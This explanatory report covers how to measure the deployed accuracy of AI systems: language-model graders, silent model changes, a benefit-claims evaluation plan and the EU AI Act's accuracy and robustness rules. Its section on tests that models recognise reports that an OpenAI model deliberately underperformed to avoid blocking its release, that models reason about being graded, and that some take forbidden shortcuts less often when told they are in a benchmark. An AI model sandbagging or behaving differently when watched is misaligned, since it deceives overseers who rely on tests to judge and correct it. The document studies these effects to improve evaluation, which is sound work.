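When a language model grades replies, the usual safeguard is to have people check a sample of its decisions. For HealthBench, a 2025 test from OpenAI, 262 doctors helped to write criteria for judging replies in 5,000 health conversations, such as whether a reply tells the user to seek emergency care. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether each reply meets the criteria. OpenAI compared its decisions with doctors' decisions on the same replies, using the macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to recognising criteria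 that a reply meets and criteria that it doesn't. A perfect grader scores 1, and deciding by coin toss scores about 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 and did better than the average doctor in five of the seven subject areas. It is therefore a reasonable stand-in for one doctor, but it still disagrees with doctors often, which can make an estimate of accuracy too high or too low.

Even an excellent grader can mismeasure the rate of rare errors. Suppose 250 of 100,000 replies contain a fabricated fact, and the grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the sound replies. It would flag 225 real cases and about 100 false ones, for a measured rate of about 325 per 100,000 instead of 250. If evaluators use the same grader for the forecast and the outcome, as Williams and colleagues did, the two can agree closely even though both are wrong.

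People can easily correct for the false flags by reading some of the flagged replies. The missed cases are harder to correct for because they are scattered among the more than 99,000 replies that the grader passed. If people read 2,000 of those and find no errors, the true error rate among all the passed replies could still be as high as about 0.15%, or 150 missed cases, so the total could be from 225 to 375. When errors are common, a few hundred human checks are enough, and the prediction-powered formula from the section on estimating accuracy turns them into a corrected estimate with a valid interval.

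### When the provider changes the model

In 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy in identifying whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

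Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the study had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answers "prime" would get 100% and one that always answers "not prime" would get 0%, though neither can tell primes from other numbers. When they tried numbers that were not prime, they found that the March version had mostly been answering "prime" and the June version "not prime". The programs had failed because the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

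Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include equal numbers of primes and non-primes. Accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version less often followed the instruction to reason step by step. A model that always gave the same answer would have scored 50%, so the March version was not simply doing that. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection invalidates the original figure but not the claim that something got worse. The objection also matters less to customers than to researchers. If a company's software ran GPT-4's code directly, the formatting marks stopped the code from running, and deployed accuracy fell regardless of what the model could still do.

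Accuracy can also fall when nobody meant to change the model. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three server faults had intermittently degraded Claude's answers since August. One fault initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different purpose. That share reached 16% in the worst hour, after an unrelated change to how the company distributed traffic. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's tests missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

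A customer would also have struggled to detect the first fault. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, about four questions in a daily test of 500 reach the wrong servers. The routing also tended to keep a user on the same kind of server, so some customers could encounter the fault repeatedly while a tester never saw it.

Williams and colleagues found signs of similar instability in 2025 and 2026. For the typical category of bad behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week while one ChatGPT model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. They note that OpenAI had changed the models' standing instructions and other settings during that time, so the causes are unclear. A customer who uses the same model name for six months can't assume that the error rate has stayed the same.

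### Tests that a model recognises

A test score is evidence of deployed accuracy only if the model treats test questions as it would treat real ones. Language models can often tell the two apart. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also used another model to look for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work.

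| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| SWE-bench (software bugs) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 62% |

The model relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style wording. Recognising an exam question does not necessarily change the answer, and the low rate of metagaming on the mathematics problems suggests that it mostly just solved them.

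The share of recognised cases sets only an upper limit on the damage. Suppose that a test question and a real request differ only in the signs that give the test away, and that these signs matter only when the model notices them. Then

$$|A_{\text{test}} - A_{\text{use}}| \le P(\text{recognised and correctness changes}) \le P(\text{recognised})$$

How often a model suspects it is being tested also depends on the kind of test. An alignment evaluation puts a model in a situation where it could misbehave and observes what it does. The scheming tests are alignment evaluations, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed awareness of this in 26.8% of cases. Williams and colleagues found no such awareness in four capability tests, which included SWE-bench and AIME. A high rate of awareness in alignment evaluations could have any effect on behaviour, from none to very large. The rate can't be used to estimate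 how often the model would suspect a test while sorting claims or answering factual questions, and it isn't evidence that the model's accuracy in use is lower than its test scores. But evaluators can't assume such a model is unaware of being tested, and have to check whether awareness changes its answers.

Experiments that do check have found effects in both directions:

- A model may do worse on purpose. In work on what it calls metagaming, OpenAI told its o3 model that a score above a certain threshold would block its release. The released version deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of attempts. Awareness of being in an alignment test stayed at zero on ordinary capability tests throughout the training stage that the team examined, although metagaming rose there too.
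- A model may behave better. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after a line in the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and the author calls it very tentative.
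- A model may misjudge what the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose, or a false one, moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

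Published figures rarely show which effect applies. Anthropic reported internal signs that test awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no indication of how far, or in which direction, that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Checking a model's answers for remarks about testing won't show this either. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 could identify evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned them in only 2.3% of interactions. Such remarks may become an even poorer guide, since *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

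For accuracy tests, the best remedy is to make the test resemble real use. In the table above, replayed conversations aroused about as much suspicion as real ones. An evaluator can also give the model the same questions with and without signs of a test and compare the scores. If the scores match, those signs probably don't affect them, though others might.

### An evidence plan for sorting benefit claims

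Suppose an agency receives 20,000 benefit claims a month, of which about 4,000 are complex enough to need an experienced caseworker. It wants a hosted language model to label each claim "standard" or "complex". A complex claim labelled "standard" may be wrongly refused, so the agency decides that the model may miss at most 10% of complex claims. It also limits how many standard claims the model may send to experienced caseworkers, because a model that labelled every claim "complex" would miss no complex claims. NIST (2026) has published a framework, TEVV-Athlon, for fitting an evaluation to one application in this way.

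**The agency can build a test from its own claims.** It draws recent claims at random. Two caseworkers label each one without seeing the model's answer, and a third settles disagreements. These claims have never been public, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 complex claims. If the model missed 14 of them, the miss rate would be 7%, with a 95% interval of 4.2% to 11.4%, so the true rate could still be above the limit. With 500 complex claims and 35 misses, the interval would be 5.1% to 9.6%. The agency should choose the larger sample before it starts, because adding claims until the result looks good raises the chance of a false pass.

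**Wrong rules and instability.** If claims on paper forms have usually been complex, the model may have learned to label scanned claims as complex. Staff can check by copying the same claims into paper and electronic formats and seeing whether the labels change. They can also see whether labels change when they add spelling mistakes, translate statements or run the model again. These tests show which claims need extra care, but the agency shouldn't average the results into its accuracy figure unless it knows how common each condition is.

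For a month, the model silently labels every incoming claim, using the same software and instructions it will have later, while caseworkers still sort all the claims themselves. The agency checks a random sample of the caseworkers' decisions and scores the model against that sample. If the model does much worse than it did on the archived claims, the claims may have changed, the software may have a fault, or the model may behave differently in tests than in use. The agency has to find out which before going further.

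After launch, caseworkers need to keep reviewing a random sample of the claims labelled standard, because nobody would normally look for complex claims there and the misses would stay hidden. If the model misses 7% of complex claims and wrongly sends 5% of standard ones to caseworkers, the standard queue has 15,480 claims a month, of which 280 are misses. A sample of 400 would contain about seven of them, which gives an interval for the miss rate of roughly 2% to 11%. Three months of samples would narrow it to about 4% to 10%. A second model that picks out suspicious claims could make each month's estimate more precise, as long as the agency still includes some claims chosen at random.

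**Treat every change of model as a new model.** The agency should use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and ask in the contract for notice of changes. When a new version arrives, it runs both on the same 1,000 archived claims. Suppose the old version labels 930 correctly and the new one 905, with 50 claims that only the old version gets right and 25 that only the new one does. The difference is 2.5 points, with a standard error of

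$$\frac{\sqrt{50 + 25 - (50-25)^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 0.9 \text{ points}$$

so the new version is probably worse by between about 1 and 4 points. A smaller set of claims, run every day, can catch sudden faults between versions, although the Anthropic case shows that it will miss those that affect few requests.

**Test labels need updating when the rules change.** If a new law sends all claims with housing costs to a caseworker, the archived labels for those claims become wrong the day it takes effect, but no drift test on the inputs would detect the change. Because the agency knows the date in advance, caseworkers can relabel the affected test claims, and the agency can rewrite the model's instructions and test them before the first claim under the new law arrives.

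## What the EU AI Act requires and leaves undefined

The benefits agency decided for itself that its model could miss at most 10% of complex claims. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, leaves the same kind of decision to the companies that sell AI systems for sensitive uses. The Act requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, metric or test for it.

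The requirement applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and public services. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices and toys, and an AI system that is part of such a product can also be high-risk. The provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, is mainly responsible for complying. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that in most cases the provider also assesses its own compliance. National authorities can check afterwards and impose fines.

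### Article 15 and the duties around it

*Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition, has five paragraphs:

1. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle.
2. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.
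3. The instructions for use must declare the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics behind them.
4. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Backups and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.
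5. Systems must resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, for example by tampering with training data or designing inputs that cause mistakes.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) distinguish robustness in paragraph 4 from cybersecurity in paragraph 5 by intention. Fog in front of a camera is a matter of robustness, while a sticker designed to fool the camera is a matter of cybersecurity. They also count distribution shift under robustness, which is a sensible reading, but the wording doesn't make it certain. A hospital admitting more patients from group B, for example, would not normally be called an error, fault or inconsistency. A provider that ignored the change could still breach paragraph 1, because its system's accuracy would no longer be consistent.

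Article 15 applies to the whole system, which may include scanners, databases and filters as well as a model. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must assess each component and combine the results, but the component scores may not determine the system's accuracy. Suppose scanning software reads 98% of benefit claims correctly, and a model sorts 95% of those correctly. The system's accuracy could be between about 93% and 95%, depending on how many of the misread claims the model still sorts correctly, so the provider also has to test the two together.

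The Act's recitals explain its articles but are not strictly binding. Under Recital 74, the appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and providers should declare the "expected level" of performance. A test score alone doesn't give that level for a hospital whose mix of patients differs from that in the test data.

Annex IV requires the provider to name and justify its metrics in the technical documentation, and to give the expected accuracy both overall and for the specific persons or groups on whom it intends the system to be used. For the diagnostic model in the two-hospital example, the documentation would have to include the separate accuracy figures for groups A and B, which a hospital needs to calculate its own expected accuracy. Frohnapfel and colleagues go further and read "specific persons" as a reason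 to report predictive multiplicity for individuals.

After the sale, the provider must monitor the system under a written plan, and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) must monitor its performance too. Lawmakers originally told the Commission to impose a standard template for the provider's plan. They dropped this requirement in 2026 to give providers more flexibility, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Until then, it is unclear whether a plan has to include any checks of the system's outputs against correct answers. A plan that relied only on testing the inputs for drift could miss concept drift.

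### When the requirements apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements six days before the first of them were due to apply. Papers from before July 2026 therefore give outdated dates for these requirements.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
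| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms the current dates. Lawmakers said the delay was mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they gave more time but left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The changes did not clarify Article 15, whose wording stayed the same.

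Some systems may be exempt from Article 15 for longer. If a provider sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private clinic could therefore buy a diagnostic system in 2030 that has never had to meet Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

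This exemption does not account for drift. An old system can lose accuracy year after year without coming under the Act, because its design has not changed. Retraining it on recent data might bring it under the Act, but it is unclear under the regulation whether retraining counts as a significant design change. A provider could therefore have a reason not to retrain.

The Commission can also limit Article 15 for Annex I products if existing product law gives at least equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply, so a provider of medical software can't yet be sure how much of the article will apply.

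Lawmakers have told the European Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 but have set no deadline. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, covers only which systems are high-risk. The Commission promises separate guidelines on the requirements themselves.

### Appropriate for what, and compared with what

The word "accuracy" is less of a problem than "appropriate", because the Commission defined it in its request for technical standards as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. The Commission also warned against confusing this with "statistical accuracy". Providers can therefore choose a metric that suits the task.

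Whether a result is appropriate depends on the intended purpose. EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, kept ranking patients well for a decade while its average predicted risk rose to nearly three times the actual risk. A provider that sold it for deciding whom to see first could cite the stable c-statistic. If the stated purpose were to tell patients their risk of dying, the same test data would be strong evidence that the model's accuracy was not appropriate.

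The reference to the state of the art adds a comparison with other systems. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must regularly reconsider the appropriate level as the state of the art changes, because the Act treats risk management as a continuous process. Their argument is about robustness, but Recital 74 applies the same standard to accuracy, so a system could fall below the appropriate level without becoming less accurate. For example, the second version of Epic's sepsis model outperformed the first at all four health systems that tested it. Someone could argue that the first version's accuracy was no longer appropriate once the second was on sale, even at a hospital where it hadn't declined. But one new product may not be enough to change the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, and the Act doesn't specify how many would be.

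### Consistent performance over a lifecycle

The Act doesn't define consistent performance either. Nolte and colleagues suggest that it could mean low variance over time in a metric such as accuracy. This would be easy to calculate, but as a legal test it wouldn't distinguish a system that is getting worse from one that is improving, because quarterly accuracies of 90%, 88%, 86% and 84% have the same variance as those figures in reverse order. It also wouldn't measure how accurate the system is, since a system that scored 60% every quarter would have zero variance.

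Accuracy scores also vary by chance. If a model's true accuracy is always 90% and a hospital checks 100 random cases a month, the monthly scores will have a standard deviation of 3 points. An authority that saw scores of 93% and 87% could not tell from those alone whether the model's accuracy had changed. A better test would compare a confidence interval for current accuracy with the declared level minus a stated tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor does something close to this.

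Article 15 also leaves open whether accuracy must be consistent overall or for each group. The choice matters because, in the two-group example, overall accuracy barely changed while accuracy on group B fell sharply. Annex IV requires accuracy figures for groups, so there is a good case for judging consistency by group as well.

In everyday language, a consistent system also gives the same answer to the same question. An agent with an 80% chance of succeeding at each task can have the same accuracy every month and still refuse a valid refund request in one run out of five. This agent passes on a literal reading of Article 15, which requires consistency in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A customer could argue that an agent whose decision changes from run to run is not robust. The outcome would depend on whether the authority looked at monthly totals or at repeated runs of the same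 task.

The Act leaves unclear when a system's "lifecycle" begins and ends. Elsewhere it uses "lifetime", and Nolte and colleagues consider two readings. The words may be synonyms, or "lifetime" may mean the years in which people use a system, while "lifecycle" runs from design to withdrawal. The Act exempts systems from its requirements during development unless the provider tests them in real-world conditions, so a provider breaks no rule if a prototype fails a stress test. But if "lifecycle" has the broader meaning, providers would have to consider accuracy and robustness during design as well as in the final test, for example by looking for shortcuts in an X-ray model before it is finished.

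The end of the lifecycle matters more for deployed accuracy. Suppose doctors adopt a new definition of a disease four years after a hospital buys a model, and the model's accuracy falls by 7.5 points. If the lifecycle lasts as long as anyone uses the model, the provider has to respond, perhaps by updating or withdrawing it. It is less clear whether the provider has to respond if it has stopped selling the model and the instructions recommended replacing the model after three years.

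### "As resilient as possible"

Paragraph 1 of Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible, which sounds stricter. Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating paragraph 1 as the general principle and paragraph 4 as its specific meaning for robustness, so that an appropriate level is one that is as high as possible. They soften this by noting that other articles let providers balance the requirements against each other and accept some remaining risk.

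"As resilient as possible" could mean having the smallest performance drop or the highest accuracy under the changed conditions. These two readings can rank models differently, as with models A and B earlier. The second fits the Act's purpose better, because a smaller drop doesn't help a patient if the model ends up less accurate.

Nolte and colleagues also note that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest that lawmakers demanded more for accidents because these are mostly within the provider's control. That is plausible for software faults but less so for drift. Epic could not have prevented COVID-19 from changing the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A provider can control how quickly it notices such a change and how it responds.

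Paragraph 4 covers feedback loops only for systems that continue to learn after sale. But even a fixed loan model can determine whose repayments a bank will observe. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers of fixed systems may still have to address such loops under paragraph 1, because the loops can affect accuracy.

### The metric can decide whether a model looks robust

Nolte and colleagues point out that a model may look more robust by some accuracy metrics than by others.

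A hypothetical model for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, shows how much the results can differ. It classifies 10,000 photographs of moles, 100 of which show melanomas. With the original camera, it finds 90 of the melanomas and wrongly flags 495 harmless moles. With a new camera that produces paler images, it finds only 60 and wrongly flags 297.

| Metric | Original camera | New camera |
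|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 95.0% | 96.6% |
| Precision (share of flagged moles that are melanomas) | 15.4% | 16.8% |
| Share of cleared moles that are harmless | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| F1 score | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 90% | 60% |

Missed melanomas have risen from 10 to 40. A provider that reported only the share of correct answers could still claim that the new camera had made the model more accurate. Nolte and colleagues mention the possibility of "robustness hacking", picking a metric because it gives a flattering result. An authority could make this harder by requiring providers to name the metric and the acceptable loss before the test.

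### Four choices behind an accuracy claim

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also use melanoma to show why no accuracy figure is purely technical. They start with an app whose makers claim 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that, as with sepsis, a program that never raised an alarm could get a similar score. The headline they cite limits the claim to "ruling out cancer", so the figure may be the share of cleared moles that are harmless. As the table shows, that share can stay above 99% while a model misses 40% of melanomas.

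They identify four choices that every evaluator has to make, each of which involves a judgement about acceptable harm.

**Choosing the metrics.** The share of correct answers counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally. One alternative is to count each missed melanoma as $U$ false alarms. The total harm is then $10U + 495$ with the original camera and $40U + 297$ with the new one, so the new camera is worse if $U$ is greater than 6.6 and better if $U$ is smaller. Most people would put $U$ far above 6.6, but test data cannot determine its value. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using any such number assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of the health service, which is ethically controversial.

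**Balancing them.** Evaluators often combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one score,

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives more importance to recall. With $\beta = 1$, the F1 score in the table, the two cameras are equal to three decimal places. With $\beta = 2$, the score falls from 0.46 to 0.40. The choice of $\beta$ therefore decides whether the loss shows up at all, and its effect is hard to interpret because the formula is not linear. Reporting precision and recall separately makes the loss visible, although the evaluator then needs an acceptable level for each.

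The test photographs have to represent the patients on whom doctors will use the system. Evaluators usually try to give each important group its proper share of the test set, but this becomes difficult with several characteristics at once. Two sexes, five skin types and four age bands make 40 groups, so 100 melanomas would give each group an average of 2.5. A provider could report a recall for every group, as Annex IV seems to encourage, but most of those figures would be based on too few cases to mean much. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend that providers document how they chose the test data and estimated the uncertainty. A common way to estimate uncertainty is bootstrapping, which draws many new test sets at random from the original one and measures how much the score varies, but if all the photographs come from one clinic, it can't show variation between clinics.

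**Setting the threshold.** Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that if a hospital uses the system to replace yearly check-ups by dermatologists, it should perform better than they do. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level may be enough. The provider must also decide whether to compare it with the average dermatologist or the best, and how to account for uncertainty in its score. Suppose dermatologists find 85% of melanomas. The model found 90 out of 100 with the original camera, which gives a 95% interval of about 83% to 94%. It passes if only the score has to exceed 85%, but fails if the whole interval has to.

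### Should standards or the law settle these choices?

Nolte and colleagues want technical standards and Commission guidelines to define terms such as "consistent" and the required level of robustness, but concede that standards can quickly become outdated. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that standards will provide these definitions. European standards bodies usually avoid hard ethical questions, and researchers don't agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses. The standards will therefore probably set out how providers should select, measure and document metrics, but leave the four choices to them.

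There is a good case for leaving the law open. A single minimum recall for melanoma systems would be too low for a system that replaces dermatologists and could be needlessly high for one that decides which patients a dermatologist sees first. EU product law also deliberately states the required result and leaves the technical means to standards, so that lawmakers don't have to amend it whenever the technology changes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept this argument and call the accuracy requirement "necessarily open-ended". They worry that providers will make the choices the law leaves to them carelessly, or without recording them.

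But under the same tradition of product law, a requirement should be precise enough for authorities to judge compliance even if no standard exists. "Appropriate" is precise enough for judging a plainly useless system, but hardly for judging the melanoma model with the original camera. A rule could set a procedure without setting figures, by requiring every provider to state before testing which population and changes its claim covers, which errors matter most and how large a loss it would accept. An authority could then check the test against the claim, and argue with the provider about whether the claim was good enough.

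### The gap for general-purpose models

Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, not to the general-purpose models inside them. Article 55 sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Such a risk comes from a model's most powerful capabilities and could significantly affect areas such as public health, safety or the market. The Act presumes it exists if training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for these models, but Nolte and colleagues found no equivalent duty to keep any general-purpose model's performance steady when data shift or become noisy.

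On this reading, the duty falls on whoever builds a high-risk system on the model. When GPT-4 began to put formatting marks around its code in 2023, programs that ran the code directly stopped working. If one of those programs had been a high-risk system under today's rules, its provider would have had to restore its accuracy, even though OpenAI had made the change.

Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, in order to identify and reduce that risk. The gap is therefore somewhat narrower than Nolte and colleagues suggest, because if a model's unintended errors could endanger public health on a large scale, its provider arguably has to test for them. But the article doesn't require any level of accuracy, and a model that wrongly sorts 10% of one agency's claims is unlikely to pose a systemic risk. The duty doesn't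 apply to models below the systemic-risk level.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps providers of general-purpose models to comply, doesn't appear to close the gap either. One of its commitments requires a provider to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This makes someone at the company responsible for systemic risk, but not for the error rate in a customer's product. The Code also carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament, only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

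The 2026 amendments give providers of high-risk systems some help. A company that supplies a model for such a system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. Most free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. The rule may be hard to apply to open general-purpose models, since people who download one often never deal with its developer. The rule doesn't mention notice of changes to a hosted model, so a careful buyer would add a notice requirement to the agreement.

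When a company turns someone else's finished AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to assess benefit claims, the original provider must share its technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it clearly stated beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignored such a statement would have to prove the system's accuracy and robustness without the provider's help.

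## What technical standards say about robustness tests

The AI Act covers products as different as toys and exam-marking software, so a provider has to turn to technical standards for the details of accuracy and robustness tests. If the provider follows a harmonised standard (one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal), authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers.

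### Where the European standards stand

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which it has asked for standards, with accuracy and robustness as separate items. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing them. They finished their first, EN 18286 on quality management, in 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. An earlier draft had drawn 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support from national members in January, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert reports that EN 18286 became applicable on 14 October 2026, after a Commission decision on it appeared in the Official Journal. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, and following it doesn't create a presumption that the provider's system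 is accurate or robust enough.

Accuracy and robustness originally shared one draft standard, prEN 18229-2. In February 2026 the committee was about to send a revised version to the Commission. It later split the two subjects and reused the number. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed Part 2 as a standard on transparency. The project pages of DIN, the German standards body, titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, list accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5, both begun on 4 August 2026. Neither page lists a draft.

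Papers and guides that still name prEN 18229-2 as the robustness standard are out of date, including a robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. DIN's entry for prEN 18229-2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary is about transparency.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the work to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures, which included a small group to finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in public consultation, the organisations could skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. Parts 4 and 5 will almost certainly miss the 2026 target, since they still need a draft and a consultation. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its consultation to its citation in the Official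 Journal. At that pace, the consultation on robustness would have to open around the end of 2026 for providers to have a harmonised standard by 2 December 2027, when the first high-risk requirements apply.

### Accuracy metrics for computer vision

The European draft standard prEN 18281, which went out for consultation in March 2026, explains how to measure the accuracy of systems that interpret images. The preview in iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* shows that it defines about 40 metrics and matches them to tasks such as classifying objects or tracking them through a video. Its scope describes these metrics as "point-in-time measurements" that do not by themselves guarantee stable performance in every setting. For robustness, it refers readers to prEN 18229-2, but that number now belongs to the transparency standard.

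When some classes are much rarer than others, as melanomas are in the previous section's example, the draft requires evaluators to use balanced accuracy, macro-averaging, weighted metrics or another established remedy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas the model finds and the share of harmless moles it clears. With the new camera it falls from 92.5% to 78.5%, a loss that the share of correct answers did not show. But the rule also appears to allow a provider to choose the macro-averaged F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for melanomas and harmless moles. That score rises slightly, from 0.618 to 0.623, even though the model now misses four times as many melanomas.

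### ISO's draft on neural networks

The most detailed public text on robustness tests is the 24029 series from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It has a general overview from 2021 and a second part from 2023 on formal methods, which are attempts to prove mathematically how a network behaves within a stated range of inputs. The third part, on statistical methods, is still a draft. National members could vote on it until April 2026, and ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* lists the voting as closed and the standard as under development. Because it is an international standard, following even the final version would not bring a presumption of compliance unless European bodies adopted it and the Commission cited it.

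The series covers only neural networks. A bank that uses decision trees could still use many of the methods, because they need only a model's outputs, but the standard would not apply to those models.

ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (December 2025) starts from the system's intended domain, the range of inputs its developers designed it for. Its main example is a speech recognition system for German as spoken in Germany. Background voices, a cheap microphone and technical terms borrowed from English can all make recognition harder, but they occur within the domain. In-domain robustness is how well the system handles them. Austrian German lies outside the domain because its vocabulary and pronunciation differ. A test on Austrian speakers measures out-of-domain robustness, and its results can help users know what to expect without implying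 that the system is meant for Austria.

The draft also treats any change in performance caused by a different mix of users as a robustness concern, for example when the developers assumed equal numbers of men and women but 80% of the actual speakers are men. The same reasoning would cover the diagnostic model that lost 7.5 points at a hospital with more patients from group B. The draft is inconsistent about whether such changes fall inside the domain. One clause places differently distributed data outside it, while another discusses distribution shift under in-domain robustness. This is a problem for providers, who have to document whether they are testing in-domain or out-of-domain robustness.

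### From first plans to retirement

The draft sets out tasks for each stage of a system's life. Most are mandatory for anyone who claims to follow the standard.

| Stage | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Inception | Specifies its robustness objectives, its metrics and the changes the system must withstand; sets thresholds and justifies them |
| Design and development | Describes the data; sets any missing thresholds after a baseline test, and new ones for newly found risks |
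| Verification and validation | Tests each part of the domain against its threshold, with each change alone where possible and in meaningful combinations |
| Deployment | Checks whether new hardware, software or numerical precision breaks a threshold (recommended) |
| Operation | Regularly collects representative data and retests against the same thresholds |
| Continuous learning | Tests the updated network on both new and earlier data, and records the results |
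| Re-evaluation | Repeats the earlier tests and documents how the network and its domain have changed |
| Retirement | Makes a final assessment, which can help in designing a successor (recommended) |

The check at deployment includes the order in which a computer adds numbers. That order is why identical runs of a language model can give different answers.

The most valuable task for checking deployed accuracy is the regular retest on recent data, but a provider could carry it out in a way that misses concept drift. Suppose a model scores 90% on ordinary scans and 86% on noisy ones, so noise lowers the score by four points. Doctors then adopt a new definition of the disease, and the scores fall to 82.5% and 78.5%. The gap is still four points, so the model passes a test that allows a drop of up to five. The provider would notice the problem only if it compared the new scores with the original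 90%, and the draft does not specify which baseline to use after deployment.

### How the draft measures robustness

Clause 7 of the draft describes its measures in words, but several translate directly into formulas. The simplest is the performance drop, with a threshold $\delta$ that the organisation fixes before the test:

$$A_{\text{expected}} - A_{\text{unexpected}} < \delta$$

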